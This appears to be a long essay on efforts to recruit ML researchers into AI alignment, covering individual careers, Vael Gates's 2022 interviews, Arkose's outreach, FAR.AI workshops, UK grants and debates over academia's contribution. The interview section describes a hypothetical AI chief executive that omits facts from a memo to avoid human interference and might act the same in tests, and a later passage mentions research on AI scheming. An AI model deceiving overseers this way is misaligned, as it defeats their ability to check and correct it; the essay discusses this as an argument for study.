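Catherine Olsson, who gave the interview with Ziegler and later helped run Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, studied computer science and brain science at MIT. She began a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University but found the work solitary and slow, and left after three years with a master's degree. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT. OpenAI gave her a programming task to do in her afternoons and evenings, then hired her as a software engineer.

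She went into deep learning partly for the pay and prestige, and partly because some of her friends were worried about AI's long-term effects and she wanted to see what was going on. Her own concern grew at OpenAI, where she realised how few people were thinking very seriously about the long term. She worked there on software that let AI systems practise on computer games, then moved to Google Brain to study how small changes to an image can fool a classifier.

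Olsson fits neither route. When OpenAI hired her, she was not an established ML researcher and was not yet very worried about AI risk. She picked up the skills and the concern in an ordinary job at a lab where people talked about safety, without a retraining programme or a deliberate effort to persuade her.

Other early careers are nearly as hard to classify. Ziegler fits the retraining route in that he was worried about AI risk first, but he had also been accepted to one of the best ML PhD programs in the world. Steinhardt was already arguing about AI risk when he was a computer science student.

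Olsson thought luck had played a large part in her own case. If she had left her PhD in a different year, OpenAI might not have been hiring people with her skills.

### Research scientists and research engineers

Leike's and Ziegler's advice about PhDs seems contradictory mostly because they were talking about different jobs. Leike was explaining how to become a research scientist, whereas Ziegler was a research engineer. Ziegler built and tested ideas from scientists such as Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which gave the scientists more time to think. Leike agreed that a research engineer did not strictly need a PhD.

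The difference also explains why Amodei and Leike disagreed about how people should test whether they suit the work. Amodei suggested choosing a model from a recent paper and trying to get it working quickly. Leike thought a future researcher should pay more attention to other signs, such as a habit of puzzling over questions nobody can answer and a talent for explaining new ideas. DeepMind's scientists did not need to be very good at implementing models because its research engineers were.

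The two jobs overlapped heavily in practice. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of an ML researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. The other quarter was keeping up with the literature and deciding what to try next, which is roughly what Leike thought a PhD was for. Ziegler hoped to do more of that quarter himself in time.

Retraining was therefore a realistic way to produce engineers in 2018, but only in limited numbers, because engineers needed scientists whose ideas they could implement, and there were few of those. OpenAI's safety team had only about six people when Ziegler gave his interview. Olsson said that her team at Google could have done much more if it had had more people able to train and advise newcomers.

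As at MIRI, some of the work did not require any ML. OpenAI's safety team had just advertised for a general software engineer, who might build a website for collecting people's judgements.

Ziegler also gave a rare estimate of his own counterfactual effect. He thought that if OpenAI had not hired him, the safety team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least half a year. That is a long time for a team of six, but much less than the whole career a recruiter might be tempted to count. He expected engineers to become easier to replace as the team grew and attracted more applicants.

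### People who tried and gave up

80,000 Hours interviewed Ziegler and Olsson because they had succeeded. Wiblin acknowledged during the conversation that one would want to know how everyone else who took the same path had fared. He asked for stories of failure but got only a few.

Ziegler knew of a couple of people who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team. They were smart and good at software engineering, but they found ML too frustrating and decided not to continue. By then the team had hired three research engineers, one of whom was due to start the following week. If the trials were for similar posts, about two of the five people who reached that stage dropped out.

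Olsson more often saw people fail at an earlier stage. They wanted to "get good at ML" in general, read a lot without a particular job in mind, and ended up unprepared for any job in the field. Many of them probably never applied to a lab, so even a complete record of rejected applicants would not include them.

80,000 Hours was also more likely to hear from people it had helped. In the same episode, Wiblin asked listeners to fill in a survey if its work had changed their careers, and explained that its donors needed to know.

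Olsson guessed that most software developers could move into a role like hers or Ziegler's if they had the time, though she admitted this was speculative. One person who dropped out of the OpenAI trials still went into AI safety, taking a job at MIRI.

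## Attempts to persuade machine learning researchers one at a time

Recruiters in the 2010s often talked to machine learning researchers about AI risk, but nobody seems to have kept track of how many changed their work afterwards. The best measurements came later. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, explained to 97 AI researchers, one at a time, why advanced AI might be dangerous. About five months later, Gates wrote to most of them to ask whether the conversation had made any difference.

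### Who agreed to talk

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to ICML or NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2021. The other five came from recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) describes sending researchers cold emails and paying them to talk for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom.

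The email looked like any other invitation to an academic survey. It mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so it probably did not appeal only to people who already cared about safety. But very few people answered. Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn money. Such people may also be easier to persuade than those who ignored the email.

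The sample was fairly junior. Of the 97 people, 38 were PhD students and only three were full professors, and the average age was about 31. The results are therefore weak evidence about senior researchers.

### The two arguments

Gates first asked the researchers whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. At some point in the conversation, 75% said that it would. Gates then asked them to imagine an AI chief executive and presented two arguments.

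The first was about alignment. The designers tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to write all of that as a formula for the AI to optimise, so it ends up pursuing something slightly different from what its designers meant, which could be dangerous if it is very capable.

The second was about instrumental incentives. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people stop them. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it leaves out the facts that would make them refuse. It does this because interference would get in the way of its goal, even though nobody has given it a goal of surviving.

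Researchers were split on both the alignment argument and the argument about incentives. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. The analysis counts anyone who ever agreed as agreeing, which makes the researchers look more convinced than they were. Under the same rule, 55 of 91 accepted the argument about incentives.

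The commonest objections to the alignment argument were:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which limits how much worse AI could be.
- Developers will test their systems and catch mistakes before release.
- Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
- AI does not need to be perfectly aligned.

Researchers who rejected the argument about incentives mostly said that designers would not build a system with such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it.

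The memo example partly answers the objection about testing, since an AI that tells people only what wins their approval might do the same during a test. It is harder to answer someone who expects developers to solve alignment anyway, because that is a forecast about a whole industry. Another 17 people were more worried about AI misuse, and 11 thought other large risks were more dangerous. Winning either argument with these people might not persuade them to change their research.

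About 70% of the reinforcement learning researchers accepted the alignment argument, compared with 43% of the computer vision researchers. This makes sense, because people who train systems to earn rewards have often seen them do so in unintended ways. But each group had only about 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why beliefs changed more often than work

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action at work.

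Part of the gap exists because the first question asked only about a lasting effect on beliefs, which an interview can have without making someone more worried about AI. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some in the second group may have accepted the argument later, but many probably just found the discussion interesting.

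The interview also gave researchers a reason to worry but no project, supervisor or money. Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no often had other priorities, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

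None of those 13 interested people later reported a new action. Of the 12 people who did, seven had told Gates they would not work on alignment, and five had given no clear answer. This may be partly luck. Eleven of the interested people answered the follow-up. If each had been as likely to act as those who had said no (25%), there would still have been a 4% chance that none of them did.

Most of the actions were probably small. Gates asked only for a yes or no and set no minimum, so mentioning the subject to a colleague could count as much as starting a research project. Most of the 12 had already ruled out alignment research, so probably few changed fields. Gates admitted that it was hard to know what people had done.

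Gates also had no comparison group. Some researchers would have changed their minds between February and July without an interview, and some may have wanted to please the person who had interviewed and paid them. The 15% is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how many people changed what they did because of the conversation, though it is still a respectable result for an hour with a stranger.

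### Were leading researchers more sympathetic?

Gates found that researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher h-index on average than those who did not. The h-index roughly measures how often other researchers cite someone's work. Someone with an h-index of 8 has eight papers with at least eight citations each. This would be good news for recruiters, who had often assumed that the most successful researchers would be the hardest to interest.

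The evidence is weaker than it seems. The median h-index in the sample was 8 but the mean was 14.5, so a few very highly cited people had a large effect on the averages. The analysts also calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores and give such people no extra weight, and the h-index is not in their list of correlations with a p-value below 5%.

Academics at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But the analysts compared more than 350 pairs of variables and did not correct for this, so finding at least one correlation that strong by chance would not be surprising.

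The finding is a reason not to dismiss leading researchers, but it does not show that they are easier to recruit. A professor can accept an argument in conversation and still have a laboratory, students and grants devoted to something else. Gates thought people with established careers tended to have more settled views, and that changing their minds took more dialogue than changing the minds of younger people. Gates also warned effective altruists against treating researchers as if they were young people who were already nearly effective altruists.

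### Which readings researchers liked

In 2022 Gates and a colleague also tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to ML researchers. They chose authors at random from the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and a third leading conference, ICLR. About 28 people read or watched the same eight pieces in a fixed order. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed and how informative it was. The combined ranking, from best to worst, was:

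1. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts about how AI systems change as they grow
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman's essay on why researchers who work on language should engage with safety
4. John Schulman's discussion of common arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment research
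7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power

With so few participants, small differences in this order mean little. The second and third pieces were roughly tied, as were the fourth and fifth. The difference between top and bottom is more reliable, since Steinhardt's piece came first on all three questions and Carlsmith's came last or joint last.

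The three lowest-ranked materials were favourites among effective altruists. In their comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Recruiters probably chose badly when they sent researchers whatever they themselves had found convincing.

But the test measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed what they did, which is what recruiters need to know. Participants read the introduction and first three posts of the most popular text. These said little about alignment and did not explicitly claim that AI could threaten human survival, so they were easy to agree with. One critic guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment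 was a real field and why people worried about it.

Other readers defended the gentle approach because they thought someone who started thinking about how AI systems change with size might reach the worrying conclusions on their own, or be more open to them a year later. That is plausible, but the test provides no evidence for it because nobody asked participants how much each piece had changed their minds or what they did next.

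Gates's talk came second even though it discussed alignment and existential risk at length. Participants knew that Gates was running the survey, so they may have been polite, but Gates doubted that this mattered much because they criticised the talk and the other pieces quite freely. The talk was about the opinions of other ML researchers, so perhaps participants could accept a discussion of catastrophe as long as it began with objections they shared.

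Authors' reputations may also have affected the ratings. An ML researcher who calls a philosopher's argument speculative might call the same argument insightful if it came from a well-known colleague. Gates agreed that status seemed important, but the test could not separate its effect from that of the content. To do so, the organisers would have had to give some participants the same text under a different name.

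### Arkose's 311 calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that did this kind of outreach full time. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke one-on-one with 311 ML professionals, including professors, postdoctoral researchers and engineers. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one.

The caller explained the catastrophic risks, described safety research close to the person's own field and suggested jobs, grants or courses. Arkose could also introduce people to one of 41 expert advisers. It often stressed to academics that safety was a legitimate subject on which they could publish at top conferences and get funding. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar case in 2016.

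About 58% of the calls came from emails to people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The overall response rate was 2.3%, so Arkose must have sent roughly 8,000 emails to get these 179 calls. The rate had earlier fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% when Victoria Brook replaced Gates as director. Arkose had written first to the people it thought most likely to be interested, and Brook worked from Britain, which left fewer convenient call times for Americans.

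The emails reached people who were new to AI safety. Arkose judged that 46% of the professionals it spoke to through direct outreach had no prior knowledge of the subject, and that another 25% were sympathetic but largely unfamiliar with it. Its other calls were with people who had been referred or had applied, including some who had been through MATS or 80,000 Hours and already knew much more.

### What the callers' feedback is worth

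Arkose's best-known result is that 78% of the professionals who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so the 78% is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose called. The true share could be from 41% to 88%, depending on what the others would have said. As with the MATS surveys, the reported figure is probably too high.

Arkose reported in 2024 that, of the 86 people who had answered, 61.6% felt the call had brought their involvement forward by up to three months and 13.9% by three to twelve months. Another three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory.

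If "up to three months" meant six weeks on average and "three to twelve months" meant seven and a half months, the people who answered gained an average of about two months. If those who did not answer gained nothing, the average is about one month per call.

Arkose estimated that each call would cost about $1,000 in the following year, including the cost of all its other work. Its past calls seem to have cost more. It had received $693,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on long-term risks. If it spent all of this, the average was about $2,200 per call, though the money also paid for setting up the organisation and for its website.

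Even at $2,200, an extra month of a senior researcher's time would be a bargain, since Farquhar estimated that employing a researcher at an industrial lab cost about $25,000 a month. But a month's acceleration is not necessarily an extra month of research. Someone who read two safety papers in May instead of June could give the same answer as someone who started a new project a month early.

The answer is also hard to interpret for people who had never heard of AI safety. To say that a call brought their involvement forward by two months, they had to guess when they would otherwise have become involved, and many might never have. The call's real effect on those people could be much larger than two months, or nothing if they lost interest a week later.

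The evidence about what people did is more useful, but there is very little of it, and it probably has the same bias. Arkose sent a form six months after each call. After 223 calls it had 12 answers, though some of the calls were too recent for the form to have been sent. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done.

If those three were the only people who did new research, Arkose spent about $74,000 on each at its own estimate of $1,000 per call, or about $165,000 at the higher figure. FLI's typical project grant in 2015 was $130,000, so the two methods may have had similar costs, although Arkose was not paying for the research itself. Arkose's cost per project would be lower if some of the people who did not answer also started projects.

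When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, its staff said that privacy made it hard to share specific successes publicly. That was fair to people who had agreed to a private conversation, but it meant outsiders could not check whether any professor had moved into safety.

### Why Arkose closed

Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in building up the field and several smaller ones. It needed at least $200,000 to continue for another year. Several funders told Arkose that it came close to meeting their standards.

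Funders gave Arkose little explanation, and often none. Its staff guessed that funders might have worried about approaching such senior researchers, since a call that went badly could make a researcher less interested in AI safety. They stressed that this was only a guess and that there were probably several reasons.

The worry is reasonable, because a clumsy email to 8,000 published researchers could make the whole subject look amateurish to the people recruiters most want to impress, whereas a clumsy course for students wastes a few weeks of their time. Arkose said that a few people had found its calls actively unhelpful, though it thought such cases were rare. The quality of the calls does not seem to have fallen when Gates left. Among those who gave feedback, 76% reported acceleration after a call with Brook, compared with 79% for Gates.

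While still looking for funding, Arkose had listed three ways it might fail. There might be too few suitable researchers for cold emails to work. One conversation might not be enough to get people to change direction in mid-career. And safety organisations might not need more researchers, because many of the best jobs were already very competitive.

Any of these could have put off a funder, but the second fits the evidence best. Gates's interviews had already shown that people interested in alignment wanted a specific question and some support. Arkose offered suggestions and introductions, and 114 people set themselves goals for it to check, but it could not offer anyone a salary or a research grant.

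Another possibility is that the funders were wrong. Arkose was cheap, and most of the people it emailed would probably not have heard about safety from a bootcamp or a fellowship. A funder with doubts could have paid for a trial that invited a random half of 600 suitable researchers to a call and compared what both groups had published two years later. But so few people replied to cold emails that even this trial might have missed a worthwhile effect.

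### Workshops for established researchers

By the time Arkose closed, Gates had moved to FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research and runs workshops. FAR.AI had no such trouble raising money. In 2025 it won commitments of over $30 million for its research and its efforts to build the field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main backers included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had funded Arkose.

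According to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop*, the series brings together top ML researchers and practitioners from industry, academia and government. The events last a day or two and consist mostly of talks and discussion. Researchers can hear about safety from colleagues they respect, which is what participants in the readings test said they wanted.

Attendance at FAR.AI's alignment workshops has grown since 2024. FAR.AI counted 129 participants in Vienna (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*), over 150 researchers in Singapore (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*), and more than 300 people in San Diego, just before NeurIPS met there (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*). In 2026, it reported more than 200 people in London (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*) and nearly 200 in Seoul (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*).

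These figures measure interest, but it is hard to tell how much of that interest is new. Stuart Russell and Jan Leike, who spoke in Vienna, had both worked on safety for years. The London total also includes policymakers and industry experts, and some people surely attended more than one workshop. FAR.AI's reports do not give the share of participants who were new to safety or follow up on what participants did afterwards.

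A workshop could still be worth holding even if nobody there changed fields, because existing safety researchers also need to exchange ideas. But it would then be supporting the field rather than recruiting for it, as ARENA did for participants who already had safety jobs. To find out whether the workshops recruit anyone, FAR.AI could count the participants who had never published on safety before attending and see how many of them did so within two years.

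### The UK's grants to academics

Grants can supply what many of Gates's interviewees said they lacked. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute welcomed beginners and said the problem needed experts who "may have never considered this topic before".

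According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total budget rose to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project, which is several times what FLI typically gave in 2015. The acceptance rate was at most 7.5%, compared with about 12% for FLI.

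Small budgets had weakened FLI's competition, but these grants were larger. Successful applicants could also get computing power and regular advice from an alignment researcher at the institute. A newcomer therefore had money, a problem to work on and someone to ask whether the work was useful, all of which were difficult for Arkose to provide in a 37-minute call.

The institute highlighted three of the projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, planned to apply the same tools to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford planned to make the training of AI more predictable. The third project came from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Bengio was not new to the subject, as he had been a grantee of Open Philanthropy since 2017.

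The Stanford project raises the same question about relabelling as FLI's grants did. It will test a training method that Silverstein had already developed with another researcher. More predictable training could well make AI easier to steer, but the project also aims to improve speed and performance, which would interest people unfamiliar with alignment. The economists are a clearer case of people bringing their skills to a new problem, although they too may have planned to study AI before the institute offered money.

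It is too early to judge the results. The institute has published how many people applied and how many it funded, but these figures don't show who will still be working on alignment after their grants end. The first announcement said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but by August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

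## Why recruiters disagreed about which group to favour

Many people in the AI-risk community had long doubted that experts from other fields could contribute to alignment. They thought a brilliant, well-funded newcomer could still work on the wrong thing, because the hard part was seeing what the problem was. Others thought the hard part was solving it, which takes research skill. The UK AI Security Institute later paid economists to work on alignment because it thought experts from other fields had something to add.

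### Shared assumptions or strong thinkers

*Field-Building and Deep Models* (2018) presents the disagreement as a conversation between two invented characters. Albert wants the field to grow quickly and worries that its organisations hire people too much like themselves. Ben wants it to grow slowly, so that newcomers learn what the community already knows before they outnumber its existing members.

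Ben compares alignment to a start-up. A founder who has thought about a new product for years has reached conclusions that depend on ten or more steps of reasoning and sound odd to anyone who hasn't followed them. Ben thinks a co-founder must share at least 90% of these conclusions, because the founder bases thousands of decisions on them. In alignment, the community's way of thinking helped it notice the risk from AI and produce work such as logical induction, and Ben doubts that people can build on the results without understanding the thinking behind them.

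Albert replies that some top thinkers will make many of the key inferences themselves, and gives Stuart Russell as an example. Funders could help such people with money and chances to talk to the community's researchers.

In the discussion below the dialogue, someone imagined a start-up that has to get 20 steps right in a row. Ten are common to all start-ups, and ten are specific to its product. If the start-up gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is about 12%. If the community could teach the first ten perfectly, that chance would rise to 35%. The gain from shared background makes Ben's caution look sensible.

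But the calculation assumes that the ten taught steps are true. If one is false, everyone who learned it will fail together, and an outsider who never accepted it may do better. One reader therefore suggested that people within an organisation should think alike, while organisations should differ a lot from each other. Another complained that the community did not look for expertise it lacked. MIRI was hiring programmers, but apparently not the physicists who understand hardware faults or the economists who might help with strategy.

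Russell is a less decisive example than Albert thinks. A reader pointed out that Russell had not published a detailed account of how he saw the whole problem, so it was hard to know whether he had understood and rejected MIRI's reasoning or had never understood it. By that standard, a researcher could do good safety work for years without showing that they shared the right assumptions.

The two characters end up with fairly similar views. Both like the idea of events where leading academics and the community's researchers compare ideas, and Ben says that MIRI's researchers especially wanted people who understood their thinking and still disagreed with it. Such people are hard to find in either group. Retraining programmes mostly attracted people who already agreed, and Arkose's 37-minute calls were too short to teach a professor ten unfamiliar steps of reasoning.

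### Concerned people who fool themselves

The safety researcher Andrew Critch was worried about people who sincerely cared about AI safety. In an email that appeared in 2018 as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, he objected to the common advice that they should go into research that makes AI more capable.

He mainly feared that concerned people who worked at AI companies would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was "relevant to safety". Companies would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would feel safer although nobody was doing the necessary research. He was less worried that these employees would speed up a dangerous technology or fail to change their employers' culture.

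Critch had seen this happen among environmentalists. Someone who cared about climate change would study the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree species, and could say only that the work seemed relevant somehow. Other climate scientists had estimated their own chance of finding a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. Critch didn't mind people studying roots, as long as they didn't call it preventing climate change.

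Open Philanthropy had worried about relabelling by academics who wanted grants, whereas Critch described it among people who shared the recruiters' concern. If he was right, recruiters can't rely on good motives, because people who badly want to help may be quick to believe they are helping. Recruiters can use his check equally well on both groups, by asking how the research is likely to reduce the risk and noting whether the answer includes an estimate or only lists things that might happen.

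Even a good answer can be hard to judge. One reader gave the example of ML that needs less data, which is an ordinary goal of mainstream research but would also help a system that had to learn what people value from a few examples. A researcher who gave this reason might be correct or making excuses. Critch had no figures on how often concerned people fooled themselves, only his impressions of those he had met.

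He made an exception for beginners, who could work on whatever taught them something they needed, as long as they did not present the results as a contribution to safety. He advised them to learn at a good graduate school first and try to produce useful safety research later. This is close to Leike's advice, and it is a reason not to hurry half-trained enthusiasts into AI companies.

### Yudkowsky's doubts about hired geniuses

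Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected much more of what recruiters were doing. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that funders could not pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He meant people whose brilliance is easy to confirm because their fields quickly show which results are good. He thought they might do much worse where feedback is slow and probably would not know where the real difficulties were. He also thought that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad.

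His reasoning is almost as discouraging about retraining. Yudkowsky had worked out the dangers unprompted, and he found it hard to be hopeful about anyone who had waited for someone else's argument. Most members of the AI-risk community had read such arguments, often his. But he conceded that very talented people who were genuinely interested and had done the reading, especially those in their twenties, were more likely than a random person to make core contributions. Open Philanthropy hoped to find students who roughly fit this description for its fellowship.

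No programme described so far has tested his claim at close to the price he named. Even Percy Liang's two large grants from Open Philanthropy came to only about $2.8 million, some of which paid for students. A test would also need someone to judge the results, and Yudkowsky thought the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. He would therefore have little reason to believe a funder who reported that a hired mathematician had done excellent work. He had slightly more hope for large payments made after someone had produced good work. Funders would then not have to predict who would succeed, but they would still have to recognise success.

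Yudkowsky does not seem to think that outsiders lack talent. In the better world he imagines near the end of the document, half the people going into string theory switch to alignment and make real progress. He doubts that recruiters can bring this about with money and arguments.

### What senior researchers could add

Established researchers could be worth recruiting even if they never solved the hardest problems. Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that academia has many more senior people, and that an average academic can influence policy, teach hundreds of students and apply for government money. Shlegeris replied that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers who lacked very smart ideas about long-term alignment. Both may be right, because a supervisor can teach a student to run a sound experiment without knowing which experiments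 matter for advanced AI.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that academic standing would help the field because the public uses it to tell science from quackery. It adds that researchers who have to publish papers must solve concrete problems. Critics answered that the need to publish pushes people towards whatever they can finish soon with current systems. One critic thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needed a solution in ten.

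Another critic predicted that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would happily take the money, and its professors would do the work they had already planned and add "AGI safety" to their CVs. This critic was more open to funding a specific project by someone like Russell or Steinhardt, because a funder could compare it with projects outside academia.

The most promising idea in that discussion was to divide the work. The AI-risk community would define problems and build tests for them, and academics would compete to solve them, as they had competed to label images in the ImageNet dataset. Amodei and colleagues had tried something similar in 2016 with their five problems. One participant doubted that anyone could usefully simplify alignment while the field was so young, and suspected that whoever managed it might already have solved the hardest part.

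### How beliefs about AI led to different recruits

People's views on recruiting depended heavily on what they expected advanced AI to be like. Leech's argument rests on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will carry over to aligning AGI. Judging by public statements, he guessed that Amodei, Christiano, Olah, Olsson and Steinhardt all put a lot of weight on it. Four of the five had worked on ML at OpenAI or Google, where they studied current systems every day.

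MIRI was much more doubtful, so it looked for people who might help find new foundations for AI. Leech originally wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 belonged to its ML agenda. A reader replied that MIRI had never done much work on that agenda because the key researchers had left, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed and Leech accepted. MIRI therefore had even less use for ML skill than the original figure implied.

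| Belief about the problem | What is hardest to find | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Work on current systems will carry over, and much ordinary research helps | ML research skill | Established ML researchers |
| Work on current systems will carry over, but only if researchers aim it at advanced AI | ML skill and concern in the same person | ML researchers and students who already worry about AI risk |
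| Safe AI needs new theoretical foundations | Original thinking about the problem | Mathematicians and programmers who share the community's assumptions |

Leike's hiring at DeepMind fits the middle belief, because he wanted people with both research skill and enthusiasm for safety and could not find enough of them.

Expectations about when AGI would arrive also mattered, but they did not favour one group as clearly. Leech thought that people who expected AGI very soon should not spend years climbing the academic ladder, whereas those who expected it in a century could expect a lot from universities even if they thought badly of them. Dewey drew almost the opposite conclusion about short timelines and favoured paying doctoral students.

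Some later advice to newcomers puts much more weight on ML. *AGI safety career advice* tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research "is useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and to plan on working with AI models regularly even if they prefer theory. This is one guide's opinion, but ARENA and MATS also select people partly for technical ability.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

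Leech tried to put a number on how much ordinary academic work was already helping. His formula for the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety, SR, is:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that deals with short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Capabilities work is therefore discounted by both CS and SL when counting its contribution to long-term safety, while short-term safety work is discounted only by SL.

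The following inputs are illustrative and are not Leech's. Suppose that 70% of academic AI work is on capabilities and 3% is on short-term safety, that 5% of the capabilities work helps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work helps in the long term. Then:

SR = (0.70 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.03 × 0.10) = 0.0035 + 0.0030 = 0.0065

The midpoint of Leech's range for academic computer scientists working on AI is 93,500, and 0.65% of that is about 608 people. He assumed that their work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at AGI, which makes them equivalent to about 122 safety researchers. He also cited a review of safety research in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. On these figures, academia contributes slightly more than half of the total.

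Other inputs would be just as easy to defend. The formula can be rewritten as SL × (C × CS + S), so the result is proportional to SL. Academia contributes the equivalent of 12 researchers if only 1% of short-term safety work helps in the long term, and 365 if 30% does. SL expresses the mid-term safety hypothesis as a number, and Leech had no measurement of it. People who disagreed about whether current work would carry over were therefore bound to disagree about how much academia contributes.

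Shlegeris thought there was roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right. His own guess was that the community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, which he thought implied a much bigger discount than 80%. Using the illustrative figures, if 110 people in the community did 70% of the valuable work, the academics' 30% would be equivalent to the work of 110 × 30/70, or about 47 researchers. Dividing 47 by the 608 academics gives 7.7%, so the discount would be about 92%. If the community consisted only of the 37 people Leech knew to be working full time, the discount would be 97%.

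Moving from 80% to 92% cuts academia's contribution by more than half. But a 70 to 30 split is only a little over two to one, so Shlegeris's guess is compatible with Leech's main claim that the two contributions were of the same order of magnitude. They disagreed more about the value of a typical academic's work than about whether academia as a whole mattered.

A large discount can be a reason to recruit academics. If aiming their work at AGI removes the whole discount, someone already doing relevant work becomes five times as useful when the discount was 80%, and about 13 times as useful when it was 92%. One of Leech's readers made much the same point. This reader was unsure whether ignorance of the larger risk made research 10% or 98% less useful, but thought that a large loss meant huge gains from getting academics to work on the problem for the right reasons.

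How much difference it would make to persuade academics depends on why their work is less useful. It could make a large difference if they are just trying to do something else, but very little if, as Yudkowsky thought, they can't see where the real difficulties are.

Leech also looked for results from academia and listed nine from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, but two from the community in 2019 alone seemed more significant to him. Shlegeris pointed out that this did not fit well with the model. Leech answered that the nine were only those he had happened to come across. Another reader argued that adding everything together could mislead, because safety probably needs both robustness and alignment, and no amount of academic work on robustness can replace missing work on alignment. In a later review of his own post, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and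 the argument is sound".

### Insularity

Outsiders may also notice mistakes that a close-knit field misses. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, funders and forums, whose researchers often live with and date one another. Transformer, a publication about AI, is itself close to that field and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than checking a stranger.

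Some of the drawbacks can be seen in the research. Specialists in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, complained about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers. They said the newcomers did not engage much with mainstream conferences and journals and tended to reinvent existing methods.

Another group of researchers criticised studies of scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared these studies with research on ape language from 50 years earlier, and warned that people who already expect AI to go rogue may be too quick to think they see it happening.

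In the 2018 dialogue, Ben credits the community's shared outlook with helping it notice AI risk. He and the critics may both be right, because an outlook that helps people spot a neglected danger can also lead them to see that danger in an ambiguous experiment.

The main defence of insularity is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Academic review has also become less of a safeguard. Mainstream ML researchers post their papers before review, and ICML has condemned reviewers who have ChatGPT write their reviews.

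David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave three less flattering reasons for not publishing at ML conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

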